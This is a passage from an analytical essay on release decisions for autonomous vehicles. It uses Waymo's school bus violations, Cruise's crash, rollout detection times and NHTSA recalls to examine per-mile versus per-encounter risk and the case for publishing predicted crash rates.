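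At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and 14 November, the date of the last of the 12 citations for illegally passing school buses. At its long-run rate, the fleet would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 64 for human drivers. If one illegal pass in 100 injured a child, the 12 passes would add 0.12 expected injury crashes, an increase of about 1%. That is too small to detect in a crash rate, even though the children getting off those buses faced a serious and avoidable danger.

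A per-mile rate also doesn't show how often the vehicles fail when they encounter a stopped school bus. Twelve violations would be a failure rate of 5% in 240 encounters and 0.05% in 24,000, but the rate per mile would be the same. Waymo has not published the number of encounters.

Both companies' software would probably have passed a release rule based only on a tolerable injury rate. The school bus fault injured nobody. Cruise estimated one dangerous crash in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, that is 3% to 26% of the rate of serious injury crashes among human drivers in San Francisco, so a developer could have allotted this hazard a share of the tolerable rate and accepted it. Supporters of such limits could reply that the developer should also have set one for illegal passes. That limit would have caught the school bus fault, but only if the developer had set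 it as a rate per encounter.

Comparing the system with a competent and careful driver leads to the opposite conclusion, since such a driver would neither pass the bus nor drive off after running someone over. However, the test must include the scenario, and Waymo's comparison with its attentive driver model covers only conflicts that other people start, which excludes a bus waiting at the kerb. Average drivers would be a poor standard here, since five drivers passed the bus in Austin.

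A company safety board has no fixed rule for deciding either case. Waymo's board ordered a recall despite evidence that human drivers often break the same law, so it did not treat the human average as an excuse. But the company kept its cars running near schools while violations continued. Another board with the same reports could have paused the service during the hours when the violations occurred, which would have reduced the company's total mileage only slightly.

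Under a safety case, the claim that the cars remain stopped for school buses would have failed by 22 September. An authority could then have demanded a restriction until the developer again had evidence for the claim. It would have been much less likely to stop the release beforehand, because a software update introduced the fault, and an authority that reviewed only the original approval would never have seen it. The authority also depends on the company to describe events fully, as the Cruise case showed.

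### What a gradual rollout can detect

Companies often install a release on part of the fleet first, so that a fault harms fewer people before someone notices it. How well this works depends on how often the fault shows itself. By early 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo. The table shows how long a fleet of that size would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, and how long it would take if only 5% of the cars had the new release:

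| Event and assumed rate | 5% of the fleet | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted stop, once in 10,000 km | 16 hours | 47 minutes |
| Illegal pass of a school bus, once in 1.4 million miles | 21 weeks | 7 days |
| Serious injury crash at the human rate, once in 4.8 million miles | 71 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Crash like Cruise's, once in 10 million miles | 3 years | 7 weeks |
| Crash like Cruise's, once in 100 million miles | 29 years | 17 months |

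A trial on a few cars catches frequent misbehaviour well but is nearly useless for detecting rare harm. The school bus fault fits this pattern. The release was dated 20 August, and the first known violation came a month later, about a week after most of the fleet had the software. The response was fairly quick, as a fix was decided on 38 days after that violation and fully installed 18 days later.

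A single event may also be due to chance, so showing that a release is worse than the last one takes longer. Suppose a new version doubles Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about 13 million miles of driving. The whole fleet covers that in a little over three weeks, but 5% of the fleet would take more than a year, which is longer than most releases stay in service.

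These times assume that the cars meet the hazard at a steady rate and that somebody recognises it. Neither assumption holds for school buses. If a company tries out a release in July, its cars will meet hardly any school buses, however many miles they cover, so the company would do better to count encounters and extend the trial until it has enough. Violations can also go unrecognised, and some came to light because the district had put cameras on its buses.

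Waymo has found other hazards in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a software recall after collisions with chains and gates, none of which caused injuries. In April 2026 an empty car encountered a flooded road. Waymo changed its operations the same day and then issued another recall, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 systems that might drive into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A hazard analysis should list both floods and roadworks, so Waymo apparently learned in service that its existing measures were not good enough.

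A crash can also involve a rule violation. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash counts in the injury rate, but only a reconstruction of the event could show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

### Predictions nobody has published

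The most direct test of a release decision would be to compare the risk the company predicted with the risk observed after release. Favarò and colleagues write that data from the road should eventually confirm estimates made before deployment. Waymo has the data to make this comparison, because it predicts collision rates for every release candidate and publishes its crashes afterwards. But neither Waymo nor any other operator appears to have published a release's predicted rate alongside the rate later observed.

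In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 95% reduction in serious injury crashes on public roads looks compatible with these results. But the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had already had, so they could not predict crashes that only an automated car would cause. For example, the person dragged by an automated car in San Francisco suffered most of the harm from a manoeuvre that no reconstruction of a human driver's crash would contain.

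Injury predictions could feasibly be compared with actual results in a fair way. A release that covers 36 million miles would have about 24 injury crashes at Waymo's current rate, and a count of 24 is consistent with a true average of 15 to 36. If the company had predicted 10, outsiders would know that its method was too optimistic. The same release would average 0.4 serious-injury crashes, so outsiders could check those predictions only by pooling many releases.
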